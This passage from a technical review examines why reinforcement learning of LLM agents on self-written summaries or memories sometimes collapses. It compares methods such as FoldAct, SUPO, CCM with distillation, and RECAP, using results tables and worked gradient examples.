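Cai and colleagues suggest that chance in the later games pushes the model towards generic notes that ignore the opponent. Notes written after the first game get credit or blame for the result of the third, which also depends on the cards and on what the players happen to do.

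Noise may be only part of the explanation. By default, a training episode has three games, so the notes written after the first game are scored on two results instead of one, and the notes written after the second are scored on one result under either scheme. All attempts in a poker group also use the same cards in the same game, so subtracting the group's average already removes much of the luck of the deal. One additional game seems unlikely to add enough noise to cause a collapse.

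The cumulative reward also depends on notes the model writes later. The third game depends on the second set of notes, which the model writes after reading its first set, so as training changes the model, it also changes how the first notes are used. The one-step reward removes both this dependence and the noise, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Cai and colleagues could separate them by having a frozen copy of the model write the later notes. The later games would still involve chance, but the writer of the later notes would stay fixed. The player's weights never change, so the collapse can't come from the player adapting to worse notes.

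A one-step reward is also hard to transfer to search agents, which usually get no reward until the final answer. Even where it is available, it can encourage summaries that are useful only for the next step. Jeong and colleagues argue that compressing for a single step fails because small losses accumulate. In the painter example, a fact might matter only ten searches later. This is less of a problem in MemoPilot's games, because knowing a habit of the opponent that helps in the next game usually helps in later ones too.

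### Credit assignment as the cause

These experiments show that poor credit assignment can stop an agent from using summaries successfully. In SUPO, the mask changed only which attempts were penalised, but the agent's continued success with summaries depended on it. Other groups have also found the final reward too coarse. Jeong and colleagues train a summariser for a frozen agent and reward each summary by how much it raises the probability of the right answer, which gives feedback at every step. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding* describes an agent that handles subtasks separately and keeps only a summary of each. It adds rewards during the task so that the agent can learn to do this.

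But poor credit assignment isn't enough to cause a collapse like FoldAct's. CompactionRL without token-level loss, CompactionRL without the correction across segments, and the SUPO-style baseline all assigned credit less well than the full CompactionRL method. All three scored lower than the full method, but none fell below the model's score before reinforcement learning.

Any agent that receives one reward for thirty searches has the same problem, whether or not it writes summaries. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists coarse credit assignment as one of several proposed causes of instability in search agents. Credit assignment explains why some ways of training summaries work better than others, but it is only a candidate explanation for the FoldAct collapse, because both FoldAct runs assigned rewards in the same way.

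*SUMONE* (2026) compared agents that write their own summaries with agents that use a separate 2-billion-parameter summariser, after reinforcement learning on search and coding tasks. If self-written summaries were themselves a major source of instability, using a separate summariser should clearly help. The results were mixed. The agent with the separate summariser did best on SWE-bench Verified, at 68%, but on search it only came close to an agent that wrote its own summaries. The two summarisers also differ in size and training.

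### What the stable runs can rule out

The stable runs disprove a strong version of FoldAct's claim, that training on self-written summaries must collapse unless something ties the agent to its full history. SUPO and CompactionRL improved their agents without a consistency term to do this. Neither used a KL penalty towards the starting model, so such a penalty can't have prevented collapse instead.

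These results are much weaker evidence about how often collapse happens. The two papers describe about seven runs of their complete methods: three for SUPO, one for each of the two GLM models, and the two repeats with other seeds. If every run had a 35% chance of collapsing, all seven would still survive about 5% of the time. Researchers also seldom publish runs that failed while they were adjusting their settings, so the actual number of attempts is probably higher.

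Some of the runs may also have been too short to show a collapse, since the one Shao and colleagues report came at step 173. The dataset and batch sizes imply that SUPO trained for 100 steps on CodeGym and about 114 on BrowseComp-Plus. GLM-4.5-Air trained for 100 steps, and only GLM-4.7-Flash, with 180, is known to have passed step 173. Steps aren't equivalent across systems, since each SUPO step on CodeGym used 1,024 attempts, but a run that ended at step 100 might still have collapsed if training had continued.

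The loop was also weaker in CompactionRL than in FoldAct, whose agent can summarise at any turn. When Li and colleagues tested different summarisers with GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent wrote only about one summary per task and always kept its last two turns. SUPO is a better comparison with FoldAct because it allows up to nine summaries in a row and, like FoldAct, keeps no recent turns.

The models also differ in size. FoldAct's has 7 billion parameters, while those in SUPO and CompactionRL have 30 billion or more and may have written usable summaries from the start. In the invented model of a writer and a reader, the starting point determined whether training succeeded or got stuck. Later papers have trained SUPO-style agents as baselines, including *ECHO* (2026) on BrowseComp-Plus. *ContextPilot* used search models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so its baseline is the closest match to FoldAct's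 agent. Publishing the reward and response-length curves from those runs would show whether a small model can train on its own summaries past step 173.

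## Continuous Context Management: a memory that stops being updated

An agent trained on task reward can almost stop updating its memory, even when that memory is its only record of earlier turns. *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a shopping agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent learned to complete about a third of its tasks and then got worse, while an agent that kept its full history completed about 80%. Adding a loss based on the full history raised the memory-based agent's success rate at the end of training from 24% to 87%. The same loss did not stop a larger agent from declining, and it made little difference on a second benchmark.

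### An agent that compacts at every turn

Continuous Context Management (CCM) compacts the context at every turn instead of waiting for the window to fill. Let x be the task, m_n the memory written at turn n, a_n the action at that turn, and o_n the environment's reply. The policy produces

(m_n, a_n) ~ π_θ(· | x, m_{n−1}, o_{n−1}).

Each response is a new memory followed by an action. The software carries out the action, then builds the next context from only the task, the new memory and the newest reply.

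Most models did worse with CCM when they hadn't been trained to use it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.4% of tasks with its full history and 40.4% with CCM, although Kimi K3 rose from 62.9% to 64.0%. CCM reduced the text the models read per task by 76 to 84%.

Hoy and colleagues then trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent has 15 turns to search, open product pages, select options such as size and colour, and buy something. The reward is 2r + 8s, where r is a partial score between 0 and 1 for meeting the customer's requirements, and s is 1 if the purchase is exactly right and 0 otherwise. An almost correct purchase earns less than 2, while a correct one earns 10. They used GRPO to train on both memory and action tokens for 100 steps, with a small KL penalty for diverging from the starting model.

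### What task reward did to the memory

Before training, the 4B agent changed its memory on 57.6% of turns and completed one of the 128 test tasks. Its best checkpoint, at step 60, completed 32.81% of the tasks but changed its memory on only 12.9% of turns. By step 100, success had fallen to 24.22%. The table also includes agents trained with the full history and agents trained with the additional distillation loss.

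| Agent | Best success (%) | Step | Success at step 100 (%) | Turns with changed memory, best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, full history, GRPO | 81.25 | 70 | 75.78 | – |
| 4B, CCM, GRPO | 32.81 | 60 | 24.22 | 12.9 |
| 4B, CCM, GRPO and distillation | 86.72 | 100 | 86.72 | 100.0 |
| 8B, full history, GRPO | 82.81 | 70 | 80.47 | – |
| 8B, CCM, GRPO | 32.81 | 60 | 11.72 | 9.1 |
| 8B, CCM, GRPO and distillation | 77.34 | 80 | 57.81 | 96.9 |

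The full-history agents are a comparison that FoldAct lacks. They lost 5.5 and 2.3 points after their peaks, while the CCM agents trained with GRPO alone lost 8.6 and 21.1 points from much lower peaks. Replacing the history with a self-written memory made WebShop much harder to learn and probably made training less stable. The CCM runs also used the ordinary KL penalty, which did not prevent the decline at this strength.

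These are single training runs, and Hoy and colleagues chose the best checkpoints on the same 128 tasks, which inflates the peak scores. The 4B agent's score fell by 11 tasks, which may be partly due to chance. The 8B agent went from 42 completed tasks to 15, a drop too large to be explained by chance in the test.

The decline looked different from FoldAct's, where responses became long and repetitive. The 4B agent's memory shrank during training, from an average of 226 tokens to 96 at the best checkpoint. Its behaviour, however, became repetitive, and at step 100 all 128 attempts ran to the 15-turn limit. The average partial score was still 0.817, close to the full-history agent's 0.839, so the agent usually bought something nearly right, but only at the end of the attempt.

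One test task asks for a men's shirt in the colour charcoal heather (light) and size 1x. The 4B agent finds the right product, but its memory still contains a note that no search has taken place. It selects the colour, then keeps selecting it turn after turn. On the final turn it buys the shirt without choosing a size, for a partial score of 0.857. The memory has no record of the click, so each new context is probably almost the same as the last and leads the agent to the same choice. This is self-conditioning within an episode, caused by a missing note rather than a false one.

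Average WebShop rewards can hide this weakness because they include partial credit. For MEM1, the closest earlier design, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 70.87 out of 100, slightly above a baseline with 13 billion parameters. On the same scale, the 4B CCM agent would score about 82 at step 100, when it got only a quarter of its purchases exactly right.

### How an idle memory could sustain itself

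Hoy and colleagues measured how often the memory changed but not how much the agent relied on it, so any explanation of the cause is an interpretation. One possibility is that rare updates and weak use of the memory sustain each other, as in the trap in the worked example of a writer and a reader. If the agent acts mostly on the current page, taking notes may do little to increase reward, so GRPO would reinforce it only weakly. Using the notes would also do little to increase reward if they are stale.

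A missing signal would explain why updates didn't become more common, but not why they fell from 57.6% to 12.9%. The prompt may have contributed to the drop, since it tells the model to repeat the previous memory unchanged if no useful information has changed. Copying a memory is also a safe way to keep to the required format.

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this kind of trap in a related setting, where agents have to ask for information and then use the answers. In one task, the agent questions a simulated patient and updates a score for each possible answer to a medical question. Training on the final result raised accuracy from 41.25% to 61.00%. Replacing every patient reply with "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 10.75 points in the untrained agent but by only 5.50 in the trained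 one, so the agent had improved while becoming less dependent on the patient's replies.

Zou and colleagues also kept the agent's questions fixed and gave it a stronger way to update the scores. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. The agent's poor use of the answers had hidden the value of good questions, and poor use of a memory could hide the value of good notes in the same way. Their study does not cover CCM, but its "Unknown" test would be easy to adapt by blanking out the memory at test time and measuring how much success falls. A small drop would mean the agent was ignoring its notes.

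The low update rate could also be a result of being stuck, because an agent that clicks the same colour for ten turns has nothing new to write down. If attempts at the best checkpoint also lasted 15 turns, a rate of 12.9% means about 1.8 changes per attempt. The distilled agent changed its memory every time but needed only 5.36 turns, which makes about 4.4 changes. It still made more changes per attempt, but the difference is much smaller than the rates of 12.9% and 100% suggest.

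The explanation that training stops an agent from updating its memory fits the 8B agent less well. It changed its memory on only 15.0% of turns before training, so training had little updating to eliminate.

### A frozen teacher that reads everything

To train the agent to act better from its memory, Hoy and colleagues add a loss based on a teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model from before training, and its weights never change. At each turn it receives the task and all earlier actions and replies, but none of the agent's memories. It then assigns a probability to each token of the action that the agent, or student, has already chosen, without generating any text itself.

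For an action token a, let h be the full history and c the student's compressed context, including the memory it has just written. The confidence gap and the gate are

Δ = log π_0(a | h) − log π_θ(a | c)

g = σ(5Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5Δ)),

where π_0 is the teacher and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The factor 5 is the parameter β, which sets how sharply the gate responds to the gap. The distillation loss is the average of −g log π_θ(a | c) over all action tokens. Training treats g as fixed, multiplies the loss by 0.01 and adds it to the GRPO loss.

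Suppose that the student has already selected the shirt's colour but has no note of it. It now selects the colour again with probability 2/3 and the size with probability 1/3. The teacher can see the earlier click and gives the size 2/3 and the colour 1/3. These numbers are invented, and each action counts as one token for simplicity. The gates are

- for the size, Δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and g = 1/(1 + 2^(−5)) ≈ 0.97;
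- for the colour, Δ = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69 and g = 1/(1 + 2^5) ≈ 0.03.

Both gates are positive, so the loss makes whichever action the student took more likely, but it gives the size 32 times the weight. Averaged over the student's choices, the push towards the size, measured on its log-odds, is

1/3 × 2/3 × (0.97 − 0.03) ≈ 0.21

before the factor of 0.01. With equal gates, the two pushes would cancel on average.

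The gate never exceeds 1, so a single token on which teacher and student disagree sharply can't dominate the update. Because the teacher's weights are fixed, training also can't reduce the loss by making the behaviour under the full history worse, which FoldAct may have allowed. However, the teacher doesn't improve with the student, unlike the one in *RECAP*, which changes with the policy.

The gate comes from SDAR, the method Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their teacher is the current model with extra written advice about the task in its context, not a frozen model with the full history. Of the settings they tried, β = 5 worked best, and raising the loss weight from 0.01 to 0.1 severely reduced performance. Hoy and colleagues also use β = 5 and a loss weight of 0.01.

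### Better notes from a loss on actions

With distillation, the 4B agent's success at step 100 rose from 24.22% to 86.72%, above the 75.78% of the agent with the full history. In the shirt example, it searched, opened the product, selected the colour and size, and bought the shirt in five turns. It also changed its memory on every turn, although the new loss covers only action tokens. Hoy and colleagues suggest that better use of the memory made GRPO more effective at training the memory as well. That fits the idea of a trap, because notes start to affect the reward once the agent acts on them.

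The teacher can't do this alone. When Hoy and colleagues kept the distillation loss but removed GRPO, the 4B agent completed none of the 128 tasks at step 100 and the 8B agent completed one. The teacher itself performs poorly on the shopping tasks. With the full history, the untrained models completed only 3.91% and 16.41% of tasks, though their prompts had a tighter length limit than the teacher's. The teacher may mainly help by recognising which steps the agent has already taken, while the task reward teaches the agent what leads to a correct purchase.

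This experiment would be more informative with a record of how often the memory changed. A rise in updates without GRPO would mean that the action loss was altering the memory directly through the shared weights. If updates stayed rare, the reward-based explanation would be more convincing.

A memory that changes every turn isn't necessarily a good one. In the shirt example, the distilled agent's memory includes the line "Current step: 4 (Select size)", and the step number alone makes the memory change every turn. The same memory records the size as selected before the agent has clicked on it. The models could not write separate reasoning before acting, and the memory comes first in each response, so the agent may be using it partly to plan its next action. Some of the gain may come from planning rather than remembering.

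The loss may also have helped by keeping the model close to its starting point. After GRPO alone, the 4B agent scored 10.1 points lower than the original model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. With distillation, it lost only 1.0 point. But the 8B agent gained 1.4 points on that test after GRPO alone, even though its WebShop success fell the furthest, so general damage to the model can't be the whole explanation.

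### A loss that ignores its teacher

Any loss of this form might have produced some of the improvement. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested SDAR and nine other methods against GRPO in agents that don't write memories. One of the ten sets β to zero, which fixes every gate at 0.5. The teacher's scores then don't affect the gradient, and the loss just makes the student's own actions more likely. The table gives success on WebShop for three sizes of Qwen3.5.

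| Model size | GRPO (%) | GRPO with constant gate (%) | SDAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 70.80 | 77.05 | 63.67 |
| 4B | 66.02 | 77.15 | 51.17 |
| 9B | 70.02 | 74.90 | 74.32 |

The version that ignores its teacher beat GRPO at all three sizes, while SDAR did worse than GRPO at two of them. Each score comes from one training run, tested eight times. The gains over GRPO are between 5 and 11 points, far less than the 62.5 points that distillation added to the 4B CCM agent, so the full history probably matters in CCM. Hoy and colleagues could measure how much it matters by training a CCM agent with a constant gate.

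The constant gate does not prevent instability in every setting. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that the 4B model scored 82.05% with GRPO alone and 1.52% with GRPO plus the constant gate.

### Where distillation did not hold

The 8B agent declined on WebShop even with distillation, in which a teacher scored its actions throughout. It completed 77.34% of tasks at step 80 and 57.81% at step 100, a loss of 25 tasks. The later score is still far better than the 11.72% it reached with GRPO alone.

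The benefit was also small on Endless Terminals, where an agent works on files, logs and databases by typing Linux commands. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 60 steps and tested it on 300 tasks. The best checkpoint with distillation (step 50) solved 32.00%, nine tasks more than the best without it (step 30), which solved 29.00%. By step 60, the distilled agent was behind, with 22.67% against 28.33%. An agent trained with the full history reached 35.33%.

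The memory measurements don't match the WebShop pattern either. Training with GRPO alone again reduced memory updates, from 34.8% to 16.9% of turns, but this agent's score rose above its untrained 21.00% and then held steady. The distilled agent updated its memory on 36.9% of turns at its best checkpoint, and its score later fell by more than nine points.

One reason may be that files and settings persist between turns, so an agent with poor notes can check the disk to find out what it has done. Even before training, the full history gave no advantage here. The agent solved 20.33% of tasks with it and 21.00% with CCM, so a teacher whose only advantage is the full history would have little to add.

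## RECAP: preserving behaviour across a summary

After a good summary, an agent should act as it would have with the original text still in its context. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, November 2026) turns this principle into a training method. FoldAct also penalises changes in behaviour caused by summarising, but its loss mostly trains the model to read summaries. RECAP also rewards the model for writing summaries that keep those changes small. It raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter agent by more than four points on search and coding tasks. This is evidence that RECAP improves training, but it doesn't show that RECAP prevents collapse, because the comparison agent, trained on task reward alone, had no reported collapse.

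The summary doesn't have to record every event. *FOCUS* (2026), which describes a training-free compression method, says that, given the goal, each possible future course of the task should be about as likely after the compressed context as after the full history. In the painter example, the summary can drop every page about the second painter as long as the agent still knows not to search for him.

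### Measuring the distortion

Let h be the context just before compaction, m the summary and c the compressed context, which contains the task, the summary and the latest turn. The agent continues from c until the next compaction or the end of the task. For the j-th token it writes in this stretch, let s_j be all the text since the compaction, including tool results. The behaviour distortion of the summary is

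D(m) = E[ Σ_j KL( π_θ(· | c, s_j) ‖ sg[π_θ(· | h, s_j)] ) ],

averaged over the continuations the agent might write from c. The symbol sg marks the stop-gradient. Training maximises the task reward minus λ times the average distortion, where λ sets the weight.

The formula compares the two distributions along the same continuation. The agent writes this continuation from the compressed context, and the software then scores it with h in front of it, as in FoldAct. The method therefore needs no extra attempts at the task, but it compares behaviour only in situations that the agent reaches when working from the summary.

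The compressed context comes first in the KL divergence, as in FoldAct. This direction is convenient because it can be estimated using only tokens sampled from the compressed context. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses the opposite direction to train a compressor for a frozen agent's tool results. That direction puts more weight on options that compression makes the agent neglect.

### Splitting the gradient

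The distortion depends on the weights in two ways, because the same model writes the summary and then acts on it. For a fixed h, the average distortion is Σ π_θ(m | h) D(m), summed over all possible summaries. The product rule and the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π give

−∇E[D(m)] = E[ −D(m) ∇ log π_θ(m | h) ] + E[ −∇D(m) ].

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient for the writer, with the negative of the distortion as its reward, so summaries that change later behaviour less than others become more likely.

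The second term trains the reader. At a given point in the continuation, let p be the distribution over the next token under the compressed context and f the distribution under the original one. Then

−∇KL(p‖f) = −Σ ∇p(v) [ln(p(v)/f(v)) + 1] = E[ ln(f(v)/p(v)) ∇ ln p(v) ],

where v is a token drawn from p. The "+1" disappears because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each token the agent wrote thus gets its own advantage, ln(f/p), which is positive if the original context makes the token more likely than the compressed one does. This is self-distillation: the model with more information in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model with less acts as the student.

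Jiang and colleagues leave out one part of ∇D(m). The policy's actions affect which situations it reaches, so an exact gradient would account for the later disagreements that each action leads to. In RECAP, each token's advantage reflects only the disagreement at that token.

### A two-token example

Suppose a summary omits that the agent has ruled out the second painter. The agent then writes a two-token action, "search" and the second painter's name.

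| Token | Probability after the summary | Probability after the original context | Reader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "search" | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Second painter's name | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |

The reader's signal slightly encourages searching and strongly discourages this name. RECAP's pseudocode averages the two values to give the writer a reward of −1.09 for the summary.

In another attempt at the same question, the summary keeps the note, and the agent searches for the first painter. His name has probability 0.90 given the summary and 0.95 given the original context, while "search" has probability 0.90 in both. This summary's reward is +0.03. RECAP calculates each summary's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts at the same compaction from its reward. With only two attempts, the summary without the note gets an advantage of −1.12 and the one with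 it gets +1.12, whether or not either attempt finds the answer.

A single sampled continuation gives a noisy measure of a summary's quality. If the agent in the first attempt had happened to pick the first painter, whose name has probability 0.50 after the summary and 0.95 after the original context, the same faulty summary would have earned +0.38. Over hundreds of tokens, much of this noise averages out. Jiang and colleagues also tried comparing the most likely tokens at each position, rather than only the sampled one, and saw no clear benefit.

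The example also shows why the reader can't make up for an omission by itself. Suppose the same summary could follow from two equally common histories, one in which the agent ruled out the second painter and one in which it ruled out the first. The two histories push the reader's probabilities in opposite directions, so on average they stay at 0.50 for each name, and the KL divergence at that token remains 0.83. Only a summary that records which painter the agent ruled out can reduce it.

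### The half that FoldAct lacks

FoldAct's consistency loss supplies only the reader's half of this gradient. The writer's half is missing because differentiating the KL divergence at fixed contexts produces no term in ∇ log π_θ(m | h). Shao and colleagues also use a separate summary reward, but it does not measure distortion.

| Part of the training signal | FoldAct | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Moves actions towards those under the original context | Depends on the unspecified KL formula | Yes |
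| Rewards summaries for low distortion | No | Yes |
| Holds the original-context side fixed during an update | Not specified | Yes |
| Blames an action for disagreements it leads to later | No | No |

RECAP's formula for the reader also avoids a KL estimate with the right value but the wrong gradient. It multiplies the log-ratio, treated as a constant, by the gradient of the token's log-probability, which gives the same gradient as the k2 formula in the earlier comparison of estimators. The distillation loss of Hoy and colleagues also covers only actions, but its teacher is frozen.

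### Results on search and coding

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, with its thinking mode off, to work in a window of 32,000 tokens with up to three compactions per attempt. They used 300 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 300 coding tasks from SWE-smith, favouring problems that the untrained model solved only some of the time. The baseline was GRPO on the task reward alone, in the style of SUPO. Training lasted 150 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step and no KL penalty towards the starting model. They also trained an agent that kept its full history in a 128,000-token window.

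| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128K, no compaction | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| GRPO | 128K, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| None | 32K, compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| GRPO | 32K, compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | 32K, compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |

On search, the GRPO agent that compacted its context gained 17.5 points from training, while the agent that kept its full context gained 14.6. On coding, they gained 1.0 and 5.7 points respectively. Self-written summaries therefore seem to have hindered learning on coding but not on search, and neither agent ended up worse than it started.

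RECAP solved about seven more of the 150 search questions and 21 more of the 500 coding tasks than GRPO. Its agent also needed fewer tool calls, 19.9 instead of 23.4 per search question. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it repeats less work after a compaction. They then tested the agents with windows of different sizes but the same total allowance of 128,000 tokens. With 16,000-token windows, an agent may compact seven times, more than twice the maximum in training. RECAP's search accuracy stayed between 60 and 63% for windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and its lead over GRPO was especially large with shorter windows.

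To see what each signal contributes, Jiang and colleagues added them to GRPO separately.

| Signals added to GRPO | Search accuracy (%) | Search summary length (tokens) | Coding accuracy (%) | Coding summary length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 1,146 | 46.8 | 966 |
| Writer only | 56.7 | 1,788 | 47.9 | 917 |
| Reader only | 60.3 | 468 | 47.1 | 557 |
| Both | 62.8 | 709 | 51.1 | 1,003 |

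Neither signal improves results much alone, but combining them gains over four points on both tasks. This fits the argument that a reader can't imitate behaviour based on facts missing from its summary, and that the writer can supply those facts. It is also unsurprising that the writer's signal alone leads to longer search summaries, because RECAP has no penalty for length and a summary that copied the whole context would cause almost no distortion. *FOCUS* includes a length penalty in its objective.

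The reader's signal seems too small to explain these results. RECAP's pseudocode gives every summary token the full distortion advantage but divides each action token's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the continuation. In a continuation of 2,000 tokens, with λ = 0.1, the −2.30 in the example would become about −0.0001, whereas task advantages under GRPO are often around 1. Yet search summaries shrank by more than half in the run that added only this signal. The actual code may scale the signal differently, or the runs may have diverged for other reasons.

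The tests with different weights also point to variation between runs.

| λ | Search accuracy (%) | Coding accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60.0 | 51.1 |
| 0.1 | 62.8 | 46.3 |
| 0.3 | 62.3 | 46.5 |
| 1.0 | 62.3 | 49.8 |

On search, all four agents beat the GRPO baseline of 58.2%. On coding, two of the four fall slightly below the baseline of 46.8%, and the score drops and then recovers as the weight increases. A steady effect of the weight is unlikely to produce that pattern, but chance differences between training runs could. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and its standard deviations cover only repeated tests of the same trained model. Jiang and colleagues chose each weight on 100 separate validation problems, which is sound practice, but they still compared the best of four agents with a single baseline. The four coding agents average 48.4%, only 1.6 points above GRPO.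 The four search agents average 61.9%, 3.7 points above it, so the benefit on search looks more secure.

In the baseline run, a model smaller than FoldAct's trained on its own summaries for 150 steps and improved, but the run ended before step 173, when FoldAct's run collapsed.

### The cost of an informed teacher

Like FoldAct, RECAP needs text that compaction was meant to remove. It needs less of it than FoldAct does, because h is only the context just before the latest compaction, with any earlier summary in place of the text it replaced. The teacher therefore never reads much more than two windows of text, about 64,000 tokens here, however long the task. Jiang and colleagues report that training takes roughly as long as the baseline.

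The same design leaves some omissions undetected. If the first summary leaves out the ruled-out painter and the agent searches for him only after the second compaction, the teacher no longer has the missing fact either. The search may then be equally likely under both contexts, which makes the distortion zero. Only the task reward can correct such an omission. RECAP shortens the delay between a summary and its feedback, but only for effects that appear before the next compaction.

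As with FoldAct, behaviour under the original context may not be worth copying. It was a reasonable guide on these tasks, since the untrained model scored 8.5 points higher on search with its full history than with summaries. But if the agent acts better because a summary drops an old mistake, RECAP penalizes the change as distortion. The penalty affects how the model writes summaries as well as how it acts on them, so the model could learn to keep mistakes in its summaries. The task reward discourages this whenever dropping the mistake leads to success.

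In *MemOPD*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher can train an agent better without seeing the old text. They trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with MEM1's rewritten memory, using PPO and a frozen 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored the agent's tokens. On tasks with two questions, scoring the tokens after the accumulated history improved F1 by 5.6% over PPO alone, and scoring them in the exact context the agent had used added another 7.0%. Part of that gap may come from wrong token positions in the accumulated version rather than from what the teacher knew. The result also doesn't transfer directly to RECAP, because a larger model can teach a smaller one from the same context, but a teacher with the same weights and context as the agent would predict exactly the same probabilities and teach it nothing.

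Judging a memory-writing agent by its training tasks can also be misleading, because the agent can improve on those tasks while getting worse on longer ones, without any visible collapse in training. This happened with the PPO baseline of Liu and colleagues. Over five training runs on pairs of questions, PPO raised the average F1 total on such pairs from 0.61 to 0.81. On tasks with sixteen questions, the total fell from 1.35 to 0.55 with PPO but rose to 2.83 with the aligned teacher.

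### When a model's own teaching fails

The stop-gradient keeps RECAP's teacher fixed for one update, after which the teacher takes on the student's new weights, including any new fault. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematical reasoning, warn that a teacher updated in step with its student absorbs the student's drift and then confirms it. This creates a second feedback loop, across updates, alongside the one through the summaries. In RECAP, the task reward partly counteracts this second loop, because the agent also acts in the original context before each compaction and learns from the results.

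In that literature, "collapse" usually means that a model can produce fewer different solutions, which can happen even as its average score rises. Robert and Qader cite measurements by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, in which self-distillation raised the success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* explains how this can happen when the teacher's input includes one of the model's own correct answers. Common solutions are more likely to be chosen as that example, and training on the teacher's output then makes them more common still. The input to RECAP's teacher includes the agent's history but no solution, so this bias applies less directly. A loss of variety would still matter, because GRPO gets no training signal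 from a group of attempts that all end the same way.

RECAP may also make the agent overconfident. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty. The teacher has little reason to hesitate because it knows the answer, but the student may need to. In RECAP, a teacher that can still see the page confirming a fact would not look it up again. The reader's signal therefore discourages an agent with only a summary from checking the fact, even though checking might be wise.

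Robert and Qader suggest that extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have at test time. By this rule, RECAP's reader signal is risky on its own, and the writer's signal makes it safer by putting the relevant facts into the summary.

The failure most similar to FoldAct's occurred in search agents. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with up to four turns of searching. The teacher was the current model with a successful attempt at the same question in its prompt. When the loss included no task reward, the share of correct answers stayed near zero for much of training, apart from a brief rise around step 180. The teacher often answered better than the student, but the student did not catch up.

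Yang and colleagues call this "decoding collapse". They argue that the model falls back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that look varied but hardly depend on the question, so the KL divergence between teacher and student carries little useful information. Their evidence is mostly indirect, consisting of low success rates and a shrinking share of attempts with a usable signal. That share would shrink anyway as success became rarer, because the teacher needs a correct attempt as input. RECAP's teacher doesn't need one, so it avoids this particular feedback loop. Self-distillation also deteriorated during training when combined with GRPO, which adds the task reward.

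Most proposed remedies slow the teacher's updates. Yang and colleagues tested one version that kept the teacher at its initial weights and another that used an exponential moving average, moving the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at each step. Both versions recovered after an early drop. The moving average did better, raising the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.114 before training to 0.206. GRPO with the task reward alone reached 0.348, so self-distillation still performed much worse after the remedy stabilised it.

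It is unsettled how slowly the teacher should be updated. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), whose estimator RECAP follows, also stabilises its teacher, either with a moving average or by mixing in the initial model. RECAP does neither. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), moving averages with rates of 2% and 5% led to growing disagreement between teacher and student late in training, although 5% is the rate that helped Yang and colleagues. That paper instead freezes the teacher for ten steps at a time, then replaces it with the current student. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) limits how far the teacher's output may move from a reference model.

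These problems can appear late. In *DOPD* (2026), giving extra information to only the teacher or only the student brought modest early gains, followed by worse performance and a collapse in the variety of outputs. Robert and Qader note that the collapses reported for moving teachers occur after several hundred steps. RECAP's 150 steps are too few to rule out a late collapse.

Robert and Qader also recommend testing a teacher that is given random information instead of the real information. For RECAP, that would mean giving the teacher an old context from an unrelated task. If the agent still improved, the benefit would come from the extra training signal in general, not from preserving what the agent knew before it wrote the summary.

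## Holding one side of the loop fixed

Developers can also weaken the loop by training only the writer or only the reader. Joint training changes both, as in *AutoCompact*, where one binary reward trains the coding, the decision to compact and the summary. Updates to the agent can't make the summariser a worse writer if the summariser's weights stay fixed. If the agent's weights are fixed instead, the same summary leads to the same results throughout training. Neither arrangement removes the loop within an episode. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that repeated compression hurt a frozen agent's performance, especially on longer tasks, even though the agent could look up the lost information again.

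### ReSum: training only the reader

In ReSum, training the agent does not change how its summaries are written, because a separate model, ReSumTool-30B, writes them and stays fixed throughout. To build this summariser, Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B summarise the work of a search agent, then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on more than 9,000 of these summaries. The agent can still affect what goes into a summary, because its searches determine which pages the summariser receives.

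As in SUPO, each summary starts a new training segment, but here the loss leaves out the summaries and covers only the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Another model marks the final answer as right or wrong, and all segments of attempt g share the advantage A_g, which GRPO computes over eight attempts. The objective is

J = E[ (1/Σ n_g) Σ_g Σ_i min( ρ_{g,i} A_g, clip(ρ_{g,i}, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_g ) ],

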